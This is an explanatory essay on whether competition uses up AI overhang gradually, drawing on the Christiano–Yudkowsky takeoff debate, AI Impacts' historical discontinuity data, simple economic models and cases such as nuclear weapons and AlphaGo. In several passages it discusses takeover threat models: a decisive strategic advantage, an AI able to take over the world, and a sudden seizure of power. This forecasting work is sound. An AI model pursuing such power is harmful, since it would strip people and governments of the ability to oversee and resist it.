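# The efficient-market argument that visible AI slack is exploited gradually

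## What is unused AI slack, and why might markets use it up early?

AI slack is any means of improving AI that already exists, or that somebody could afford, but is not yet in use. Developers often have some, such as computers they could afford to run, methods they know but have never tried at full scale, and abilities of finished models that nobody has drawn out. Writers on AI also call slack an overhang, often because they worry that a large amount of it might be used all at once and make AI far more capable than it was a few months before. The efficient-market argument is an economist's reply to that worry. When several parties can see slack and could profit from it, one of them will probably start using some of it early, so it will have little chance to build up.

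### Three kinds of slack

Hardware slack is computing power that could train or run better AI but is used for other work or sits idle. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by Katja Grace's forecasting group AI Impacts, describes the extreme case, in which enough machines to run many powerful systems already exist when someone finishes the software, so the first such system soon has many copies. In the opposite case, the software is finished while the machines it needs are still expensive, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

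A milder form of slack exists now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest was mostly in use, running recommendation systems, image generators and the models of smaller rivals. It counts as slack only because a leading developer with enough money could rent it away from its current users.

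Algorithmic slack exists when nobody has pushed a known method as far as it can go. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The basic method was already public, and OpenAI mostly added size. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* calls this kind of slack "software efficiency overhang" and ranks it as the largest kind and the quickest to disappear, though that ranking comes from a model, not from measurements.

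Inference slack comes from how people run a finished model. A model will often solve a harder mathematics problem if it works for ten minutes instead of ten seconds, or if its operator has it try a hundred times and keeps an answer that passes a check. This ability goes unused in a product already on sale until somebody pays for the extra computing.

The argument is about visible slack, which several parties know about and are able to use. It is much weaker for private slack, such as an unpublished method or an unreleased model, which is known only inside one organisation.

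### How to measure a jump

Whether slack is used up gradually depends partly on the size of jumps in progress, so we need a unit for measuring them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The group extends the past trend in a measure of performance and calls an advance a discontinuity if it lands substantially above that trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. To use invented figures, if chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one gained 250 at once, that would be a discontinuity of five years.

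The group's own example is close to this. In a chart of computer chess ratings, it found a jump in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. A later page, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump at four years, dates it to 2008, and gives a reason to distrust part of it. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard machines. Around the same time, the association added a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, and moved some programs to a faster computer. The average program on its list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped when the new program arrived, so some of the leap was real. The rest looks like a small case of hardware slack, since a faster computer was already available and one association, with no profit at stake, decided when to switch.

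Identifying a discontinuity takes judgment about where to draw the trend line. AI Impacts excludes a measure's first step up from zero, because such a step can be infinitely large in years of progress without being informative. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, is infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters, but people learn little about transport from it. The group also treats a discontinuity as interesting only if it reaches ten years of progress, and the chess jump is smaller than that by either estimate.

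### The efficient market hypothesis

The economics comes from finance. In an old joke, an economist and a friend see a banknote on the pavement, and the economist walks on: it cannot be real, because somebody would have taken it already. The formal version is the efficient market hypothesis. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Let Φ stand for some body of information, r for the return on a share over the next period, and r* for the return that investors normally require from a share of that kind. Efficiency then means

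E(r − r* | Φ) = 0

or, in words, that nobody who knows Φ and nothing more can expect to earn above the normal return.

The hypothesis has three forms, which differ only in what Φ includes. In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices, so a trader cannot profit by studying charts. The semi-strong form adds all public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. The strong form also adds what only insiders know. Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against the third, but he called the hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. The economist John Cochrane, in an essay on Fama for Chicago Booth, is blunter about insiders, arguing that prices usually move a good deal when inside information comes out, so they cannot have reflected it before. The argument about visible AI slack corresponds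 to the semi-strong form and does not require the strong one.

Cochrane also explains that efficiency results from competition, cheap information and relatively free entry, which let rivals take up an opportunity as soon as it becomes profitable. Traders who see a sign that a share will be worth more buy it, and their buying raises the price until there is no more profit to be made from the sign. Not everyone has to be well informed. Fama says it may be enough for "sufficient numbers" of investors to have ready access to the information.

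### From share prices to technology

People have long applied this reasoning outside finance. *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky on "a generalized notion of efficient markets." Yudkowsky is also the best-known opponent of gradualism about AI. One of the book's opening examples is someone who thinks they can easily build a much better and more profitable social network. Anyone who accepts the point of the banknote joke will wonder why nobody has built it yet.

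But AI slack is harder to exploit than a mispriced share. A trader who spots a cheap share needs only an account and a few seconds to buy it, while a developer who spots an untried method needs engineers, chips and months of work, and the method may still fail. Far fewer people can therefore compete. Cochrane remarks that other fields are less ruthlessly competitive than financial markets. Even in financial markets, costs and risks sometimes stop informed traders from acting.

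There is usually no price to watch, either, because nobody quotes one for a method that no one has scaled up. Computing power is a partial exception. Firms rent it by the hour, so the textbook mechanism is easy to see. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and thought the most likely cause was Anthropic and OpenAI buying up capacity.

In an efficient market, when a company announces surprising earnings, its share price should move fully and at once, because a slow drift would give traders a chance to profit. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect early use of slack, but no reason to expect gradual use. If use is gradual, there must be another cause, perhaps the expense of using slack or the way it tends to accumulate bit by bit as chips get cheaper.

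### The argument and the people behind it

According to the argument, when several developers know a way to improve AI that would earn more than it costs, none of them has much reason to wait, because whoever moves first gains on the others. At first nobody has the money, chips or confidence to use all of the slack, so someone uses some of it. Success brings revenue and imitators, and developers use more. By the time AI is powerful enough for the last of the slack to be dangerous, most of it has already gone into earlier systems. AI Impacts applies the idea to computing power, arguing that if extra hardware buys large gains cheaply, developers should already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reaches any given level.

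Alexander's analogy in Astral Codex Ten is a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales leap from almost nothing to millions on the day it opens one. The leap is possible only because the company ignored an obvious source of profit for years, which firms that care about profit seldom do.

The dispute is older than modern language models. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years, a transition known as a takeoff.

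Ten years later, two gradualist statements appeared on the same day, 24 February 2018. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that people work out how to make a slightly worse version of a thing before they make the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already have nearly as large an effect. The view that very powerful AI will have such forerunners is called continuous takeoff here. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, on the AI Impacts blog, Grace (2018) introduced the group's collection of reasons to expect a jump, and noted that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. She had not yet found any of the reasons very compelling, but thought she was probably missing things, since many people who had thought about it disagreed. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about one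 chance in three when he and Yudkowsky took up the argument again in late 2021.

Whether AI improves continuously or in a sudden jump affects how much warning people would get. Alexander writes that if progress is continuous, it will become obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation turns desperate, and governments will have time to respond. Developers can also test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and learn from their mistakes, whereas a sudden jump would require them to get everything right in advance. AI Impacts adds that a large discontinuity could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody else could resist it. Grace thinks someone could take over the world without such a discontinuity, but finds that less likely.

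A continuous takeoff can still be fast. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano forecasts that it will double within a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling would be far faster growth than anyone alive has seen. A later Astral Codex Ten post about the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasts also calls the term "slow takeoff" misleading, since such a takeoff can be fast. Early AI speeds up AI research a little and later AI speeds it up a lot, so progress accelerates without a sudden jump.

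### Three claims that people run together

People who say that the market will use up slack usually mean that somebody starts using it early, that the early users take only part of it, and that AI progress as a whole is therefore smooth. Each of these claims can be true while another is false.

If a kind of slack is cheap to use and can't be divided, the first firm to notice it may use all of it at once, just as someone who finds a banknote takes the whole note. Computing power can be used in small amounts, and so far it seems to have been used only in part. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to figures cited by Epoch AI. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI supposes that the two leading developers hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and that their holdings grow a third faster each year than the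 total. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. That is quick but would still take years, and there are signs that spare capacity is already shrinking. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them.

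A smooth trend in AI progress doesn't show that anyone used slack early, so it is weaker evidence for the market mechanism than it looks. The trend would also be fairly smooth if many small stores of slack were each released late and all at once, but on different dates.

Using some of the slack early may not produce a smooth trend in the things people care about. GPT-3 is a good test case because both sides cite it. In a reader comment reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett observes that the GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on one standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replies that this measure had not let anyone predict which practical abilities would appear at which model size. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that somebody can always find a smooth trend behind a shock after it happens. Christiano responded by offering forecasts on other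 measures, including the jobs AI does and how much people pay for it, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something better if those were unsuitable.

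## How does the argument for gradual use run, step by step?

Christiano was willing to forecast jobs and dollars because his argument is about how useful AI is and what people will pay for it. He set it out in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript from that September, Yudkowsky goes through the essay section by section, quoting and objecting, and then the two debate it directly.

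### From a slightly worse system to half the money

Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version comes first is nearly trivial on its own, and Yudkowsky readily grants it. The first nuclear reactor also had a slightly worse predecessor, which was the same pile an hour earlier, before it could sustain a chain reaction.

The claim matters only because of Christiano's second step, which says that the slightly worse AI brings almost as much economic growth and military power. Most of the disagreement is about this step. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay, Yudkowsky called it a "massively invalid reasoning step" and asked for examples, such as a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth 10% as much, or a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite case is the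 chimpanzee, which by his estimate has at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain, but has far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world.

Christiano uses slack to explain the chimpanzee case. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for doing science or making tools, so a small change could have made them much better at both, but for millions of years there was no selection for that change. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this unused potential an overhang. AI developers, however, do care about usefulness. If a general ability to learn new tasks is worth a lot, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, and the first systems to have it will be weak.

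Yudkowsky disagreed, replying that evolution's success with humans shows that a small change of design can add many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He also complained that Christiano had explained away the best-known counterexample and then gone back to assuming smooth progress. This complaint has some merit, because if evolution is a poor guide to AI, the chimpanzee example is only weak evidence for a jump, but it still isn't evidence against one.

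Christiano argues that if someone can raise $X to train an AI able to take over the world, it was "almost certainly worth it" for someone six months earlier to raise $X/2 and train one that could "merely radically transform the world", because the earlier builder would have had six months of enormous profits. He also makes a military version of the argument. If the full system would give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, a rival could have spent less to gain a fairly large advantage sooner, and used it to take the later builder's wealth.

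This passage supplies a motive, which the earlier steps lack, but it works only if half the money buys a good part of the value. Yudkowsky accepts the inference on that condition. He agrees that if nothing is uneven in the technology, in the AI's thinking or in the world it acts on, people should be able to get rich from a more primitive version first. So the $X/2 passage is best read as a claim about what investors do when returns are smooth, and it can't also show that returns are smooth.

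### Why nobody would leave a cheap improvement until last

AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion by answering an argument for sudden progress that it calls "brain scaling". If humans differ from their nearest relatives mainly in brain size, then a modest increase in size produced an enormous increase in ability. Differences among people seem to support this, since brain size correlates somewhat with intelligence, and fairly small differences in intelligence seem to matter a great deal for skills such as devising new theories in physics. A developer with a mediocre AI might therefore add hardware and suddenly have a brilliant one.

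The group replies that developers would already have taken such an easy gain unless the opportunity itself had appeared suddenly, for instance because somebody had just discovered a single algorithm that turned computing power into general intelligence. The computers would have been available for years, but nobody would have known how to use them for this, so the slack would not have been visible.

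The group calls the brain-scaling argument weak but says evidence on two questions could revive it. These are how far individual humans surpass apes on particular mental tasks, and how much of our success comes from sharing inventions. If most of our success comes from sharing, a bigger brain explains less than it seems to.

A related worry is that a finished AI could be copied onto a vast number of machines in a day. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. A new audio player, for example, takes a lot of work to write but almost none to copy, and it can reach millions of computers quickly. But on each computer it replaces a slightly worse player, so listeners notice only a small improvement. AI Impacts can't see how copying would create a jump, though it can enlarge one that has some other cause.

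### Low-hanging fruit and the $X test

In the live part of the debate, Yudkowsky suggested that a jump could also come from an AI system that does nothing useful until its builders learn one trick, such as batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range during training. Christiano agreed that this would happen "all the time for individual AI projects". He didn't expect it at the state of the art, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. A lagging laboratory can improve suddenly by adopting what everyone else knows without advancing the state of the art.

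He also offered a rough test. He is surprised when $X of research produces something worth much more than $X. He is not surprised when it produces much less, or even ten times as much in a case picked because it went well. If $10 million of research reliably produced $10 billion of value, many people must have overlooked the opportunity, as in the banknote joke.

AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human Go players, is an obvious test case for the argument. Yudkowsky counts it as a clear break in trend. In their debate, Christiano argued that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that mostly individual programmers had worked on, and that even then the jump is worth only a few years of progress. He expected jumps to become rarer as investment grew, until the work was limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by a shortage of money.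 AI Impacts has a similar doubt about AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned several games with one method, because few people may have been trying to do that.

The claim therefore covers only problems on which people already spend heavily, and it assumes that spending rises at a moderate pace. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

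### When does free entry bring a system into existence?

The argument so far gives a reason to start early, and economic models can help work out how early. In 1968 Yoram Barzel analysed an innovation that gets cheaper to introduce over time and rewards whoever introduces it first. He found that competition brings the date forward until the reward only just covers the cost. In 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole refined the idea with two firms that watch each other. Each fears that the other will move first, and in the racing case this makes the first adoption happen earlier, until being first is no better than being second. None of these economists was writing about AI, but their reasoning carries over easily.

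Take an AI system worth $1 billion to whoever builds it first. It would cost $9 billion today, and the cost falls threefold each year. After one year it costs $3 billion, and anyone who built it would lose $2 billion. After two years it costs $1 billion. In symbols, with t in years and money in billions of dollars, somebody builds it when

9 × 3^(−t) = 1, so t = 2.

Competition keeps firms from holding out for a profit. If every firm planned to wait three months more, when the cost would be about $760 million, any one of them could start a little sooner, pay slightly more and take the whole prize. Another firm could start sooner still, and so on back to the two-year mark, where nothing is left to gain. The system arrives as soon as it is worth building and its builder breaks even, so there is no sudden surplus. A firm without rivals would wait.

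Now add a weaker version, worth $100 million and costing $300 million today. Its cost falls to $100 million after one year, so somebody builds it then, a year before the full system. The general rule is

t = ln(C/V) / ln(g),

where C is today's cost, V is the value to the builder and g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. The weaker version costs three times its value today and the full system nine times, and this ratio alone decides which comes first. The sizes of the two projects don't matter.

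The formula also helps explain Yudkowsky's complaint about the reactor. The two dates are a year apart only because costs fall threefold in a year. If they fell threefold in a month, the weaker version would arrive after one month and the full one after two. The weaker version would still come first, but it would give only a month of warning instead of a year. Yudkowsky makes the same objection when he says that "before" might mean five days and that Christiano implicitly takes it to mean five years.

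With only two versions available, the best system in the example becomes ten times as valuable in one step at the end of the second year, and competition doesn't prevent that jump. If a firm could also build an intermediate version, worth $316 million and costing $1.64 billion today, it would arrive after eighteen months. With a version at every point on the same pattern, the value of the best system would climb steadily, though still extremely fast, at tenfold a year. Competition therefore determines when each version is built, but the growth is smooth only because there are many versions to build.

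(The example ignores some ways in which the versions affect each other. If the full system makes the weaker one worthless and the same firm owns both, the full system adds only $900 million, which delays it by about five weeks. Experience with the weaker one could just as well make the full one cheaper and bring it forward.)

### What has to be true

The arithmetic is simple because the example makes many assumptions. Seven of them matter for AI, and any one can fail while the others hold.

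| Assumption | What it means in the example | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The slack is visible | Several firms know the system is possible and roughly what it costs | A firm that alone knows can take its time |
| It is divisible | A firm can build the $100 million version without paying for the full one | Nothing appears until year two |
| It is open to rivals | Each firm can get the chips, staff and data | Nobody forces an early start |
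| It is fundable | Someone can raise $100 million after one year and $1 billion after two | The break-even date passes and slack builds up |
| Its use is permitted | No law, agreement or company policy forbids the project | Slack builds up until the ban or pause ends |
| The builder can capture the gains | The builder receives the full value | Firms start late, and the system is worth more than it cost |
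| A partial version pays | The weaker version is worth more than about $33 million | The full system comes first |

The last figure comes from the formula. The weaker version costs $300 million today. If it were worth less than a ninth of that, its ratio of cost to value would be worse than the full system's, and nobody would build it first, however useful it might be as preparation for building the full system.

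Capturing the gains is hard to combine with openness to rivals. Rivals force an early start before anyone builds the system, but afterwards they may copy it and drive down its price. Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2021 about coding assistants, saying that with more than one competitor, the sellers may earn much less than the value their products create. If a builder could keep only half the value in the example, both versions would arrive about seven and a half months later. By then the full system would cost $500 million and still be worth $1 billion to the world, so some of the sudden surplus would return and go to customers. Competition uses up slack on schedule only if rivals are free to compete to build the system and the winner then keeps most of its value for a while, as a patent holder does.

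Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most sharply over whether weaker AI systems would be profitable. Yudkowsky thinks regulation removes most of their value. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval takes years, and a perfect translator doesn't remove the legal barriers to trade or hiring abroad. In his view, cleverness is profitable only when it is great enough to get around the bureaucracy, which is why Bitcoin succeeded and a slightly better version of earlier digital money would not have. Christiano answered that people could still make solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and other goods more cheaply, and thought it improbable that every country would refuse them. Christiano has the easier case to make on this point, because he needs only some large markets where a weaker system can earn money, while Yudkowsky needs nearly all of them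 to be closed.

Christiano conceded more about permission. He said a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons that had nothing to do with its abilities, and then one day became willing. On visibility, Yudkowsky objected that the argument assumes a world without valuable secrets, where nobody could spend $1 billion on the right path to powerful AI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. He thought much of the history of technology looked quite different.

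### Why the conclusion is about value per dollar

Even if every assumption holds, the argument doesn't imply that all measures of AI will improve smoothly. Free entry guarantees only that each version in the example returns exactly one dollar of value per dollar of cost on the day somebody builds it. The full system might think a thousand times as fast as the weaker one, or do something the weaker one couldn't do at all, without changing that ratio.

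AI Impacts argues that when people expect an advance to bring outsized gains, they put more effort into it, until the effort has used up a large part of the gains. For example, a gun that became far more useful above a certain bullet speed would also become far more expensive to develop, so the buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price. The group therefore expects the things people pay for to progress more smoothly than technical measurements do. It thinks nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they brought a leap in explosive power for a given weight but no obvious leap in destruction per dollar. It says this is a theoretical argument and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

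The breadth of the measure also matters. AI Impacts expects miles travelled per dollar to be jumpier for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and jumpier for all scooters than for transport as a whole. Travellers mostly want to get somewhere, so a new scooter has to compete with every other way of getting there. For AI, the broad measure might be the cost of getting a given piece of work done by any combination of people and machines, while a score on one test is more like the figure for a single brand of scooter.

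The argument offers limited reassurance because it counts only value to the builder. A weapon worth exactly what its owner paid for it passes the test, but it can still come as a terrible shock to the people it is aimed at, and the builder's accounts include neither their losses nor their surprise. Free entry makes it less likely that one firm will get an enormous bargain, which gives some protection against a cheap and sudden seizure of power but much less against an expensive one.

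### Smooth on average, or smooth in fact?

Start-ups seem to contradict the claim that opportunities disappear as soon as they become profitable. Small teams regularly succeed where large, rich companies have failed, and a few turn a small investment into a fortune.

The usual reply is to count the failures too. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of a hundred start-ups, and each has a one in a hundred chance of becoming worth $1.1 billion and is otherwise worthless. On average, each $10 million investment produces $11 million of value. A 10% return is unremarkable for such a risky investment, so investors have not overlooked an easy profit. A winner is worth 110 times the investment, but looking only at the winner is the mistake Christiano tried to guard against when he allowed for cases picked because they went well.

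That saves the economic part of the argument, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth. In the same example, there is a 37% chance that all hundred companies fail. Otherwise, at least one of them suddenly becomes worth over a billion dollars. The expected path is smooth, but no actual outcome follows it. The efficient market hypothesis has the same limit, because the equation in Fama's paper makes the average surprise zero without restricting how large each surprise can be. Competition can remove the jumps that people see coming, but not those caused by discoveries that nobody could have predicted.

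The total becomes more predictable as the number of start-ups grows. With ten thousand such start-ups, about a hundred would succeed, and the total would land within 10% of its average about seven times in ten. This is probably the best reason to expect AI progress to be smooth in practice, because that progress combines a great many modest improvements to chips, data and training methods, and good and bad luck mostly cancel out. But the projects must succeed or fail more or less independently, which is doubtful when the leading developers hire from one another and try similar ideas. It must also be true that no single success is large compared with the whole field. One discovery that mattered more than everything else that year would cause a jump, however many other projects were under way.

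Yudkowsky suspects that the important discoveries are of this kind, and that they happen away from where most of the money goes. Spending on the Wright brothers' aeroplane was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first atomic bomb came from an unlikely area of military research. Companies were spending billions on better software when AlphaGo appeared, but hardly anyone was trying to build a program like it. A gradualist can always say afterwards that the winner was working in an uncrowded field. That may be true each time, but the theory is hard to refute unless somebody defines the field's boundaries in advance.

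Christiano granted that a new approach improving faster than the leading ones could bring a giant gain, but said the outcome depends on when people first take it up. They might do so only once it is far ahead of the old approach, or while it is still slightly worse. He bet on the second, in which case anyone comparing the two rates of improvement could see in advance that the new approach would overtake the old one.

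## Do past technologies show the smooth progress the argument predicts?

If Christiano is right that people usually take up a new approach while it is still slightly worse than the old one, most technologies should have improved fairly smoothly, at least in the ways people paid for. AI Impacts made the largest attempt to check this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020. Grace (2020) then wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps seemed "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)."

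### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts began by collecting about ninety suggestions of inventions with a reputation for suddenness, many from people who answered its questions on Facebook and Quora. It then looked for related measures, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and kept those with usable historical data. This gave it 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, guns, books and chess programs.

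The researchers measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years since the previous data point. In their example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. They call a jump large if it reaches 100 years, and robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

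Grace and her colleagues found that 63 events had caused 88 jumps, each equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. For 48 of those events, the earlier trend was so short, sparse or uneven that Grace did not find the jump clearly remarkable. Ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
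| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic (passenger speed also jumped) | 351 |
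| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Some of these jumps are easy for a gradualist to accept, because there was no profit to attract anyone earlier. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, and the previous record was about one mile. It was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and the German army used it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time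 but not worth building.

The transatlantic telegraph fits the argument less well. The first cable carried short messages in hours instead of more than a week, but it failed after about a month. Its backers needed eight more years to lay a working replacement, mostly because they could not raise the money. The slack was visible and valuable, but it stayed unused. Investors did have some reason to be wary of a cable that had failed so quickly.

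A jump may also mark the start of faster progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the pace of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials without electrical resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity at temperatures much above the old record, so the discovery revealed slack nobody had known about.

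### Features jump more than performance

AI Impacts distinguishes product features, which are good to have but not the point of an activity, from performance, which is how well the activity does its job, and from its value after costs. Ship size is a feature, and the real price of books is a rough measure of value. The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. None of the six performance trends had a jump equal to a century of progress, and the three value trends had no jumps.

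The argument predicts this difference, because people pay for performance and value. But nine trends are a small sample. Even if 28% of all such trends contained a large jump, a sample of nine would contain none about one time in twenty. Value is also hard to measure, so the researchers could more easily have overlooked a jump in it.

Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. They are the chess ratings and the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. A neural network called AlexNet won the contest in 2012, which led many researchers to switch to such networks, but the group had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. The data for both trends end too early to show whether AI progress has stayed on trend since 2024.

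### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Christiano. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The Nagasaki bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, weight for weight. How many years of earlier progress that jump equals depends on the shape assumed for the old trend. Explosives would have needed about three million years to catch up if they had kept gaining the same amount each century, but only about 5,600 years if they had kept gaining the same percentage, which is much closer to AI Impacts' figure.

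The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of a trend of steady percentage growth. Warships of the period had been growing faster and faster, and if the same accelerating curve applied to all ships, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The jump is very large under either trend, but in a less extreme case the choice of trend can decide whether an advance counts as a jump at all.

The choice of what to measure matters even more. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, proposed energy per dollar as a better measure if the aim was to blow things up cheaply. On that measure, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear advance, though it calls the evidence weak. Grace's explanation in the 2015 essay is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are plenty of small improvements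 to find.

That may explain why ordinary explosives got steadily cheaper, but not why the atomic bomb cost about as much for the same explosive energy. A few years before 1945, most physicists did not think such a bomb was possible, so nobody had considered investing in one and decided against it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people discovered the bomb after it had already become worth building. In that case, rivals could not have competed away the surplus beforehand, and the bomb should have been a bargain when it arrived. It may have been, since energy per dollar leaves out the advantage of destroying a city with a single aircraft. The cost figures are too uncertain to be strong evidence for either side.

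In a later session of the 2021 debate, Christiano called nuclear weapons the outer limit of what seemed plausible to him for AI. Yudkowsky asked whether he would dismiss the atomic bomb too, since the right graph, such as destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry, would surely make even that look like ordinary progress. Christiano answered that building the first bombs had taken the Manhattan Project years and tens of billions of today's dollars. He thought that after a few more years and a few tens of billions more, the bomb would have been significantly better than conventional weapons in destruction or deterrence per dollar, but not absurdly so.

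Christiano also thought it no coincidence that the bomb came from a country spending nearly as much on weapons as the rest of the world combined, and that the project took a large share of that spending. He then corrected both claims, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35% of the world's munitions spending and the project for a couple of percent of total munitions spending. The correction weakens his point, because a couple of percent looks more like an odd side project than an industry's main business.

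### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Christiano and Yudkowsky also tried to measure the jump in Go programs' skill. Christiano first measured it in stones, a unit based on the handicap that makes a game even. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. An early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years before, so it was close to the trend. AlphaZero then added about eight more. Christiano attributed some of the gain to extra computing power and estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule.

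Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had looked back and picked a unit that made the progress seem predictable. The obvious unit, he said, was Elo, the standard rating scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Christiano answered that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he redid the estimate. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, roughly five years earlier. This gives

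3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend.

He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware AlphaZero used during play, and a little more because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. That left seven to nine years. His final best guess was ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5."

The revision matters because AI Impacts counts only jumps of ten years or more. Christiano kept his explanation that people had spent very little on Go before DeepMind took it up. If he is right, AlphaGo used slack that any large laboratory could have used earlier, but none did because winning at Go earned almost nothing.

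Chess, a rough comparison, had attracted competing programmers for decades, and its largest jump equaled about four years of progress. That fits Christiano's explanation, but the comparison covers only two games, and the chess ratings do not include AlphaZero. In a list of research projects quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts once described Go, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. Go is not among the 38 trends, so measuring the best-known jump in AI still depends on estimates like Christiano's.

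### Innovations and industries

Christiano explained both cases by distinguishing innovations from industries. An innovation usually starts as a poor prototype that few people work on and that has little effect on the world. As it improves, it attracts money and people and becomes an industry that advances by many small steps. He considered deep learning, the training of large neural networks, a typical industry of this kind. He asked Yudkowsky for any technology besides nuclear weapons that had suddenly had a huge impact.

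Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 as a counterexample, since their earlier prototypes had not flown under power at all, let alone at 80% of its speed. Christiano replied that the Flyer needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered, and that this was closely connected with why so few people were working on it. AI Impacts' data on airspeed support his view, since the record had only one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1903 and 1976. But the speed of Atlantic crossings did jump, because planes kept getting faster for years before they had the range to attempt one, and when they managed it they were about four times as fast as the best liners.

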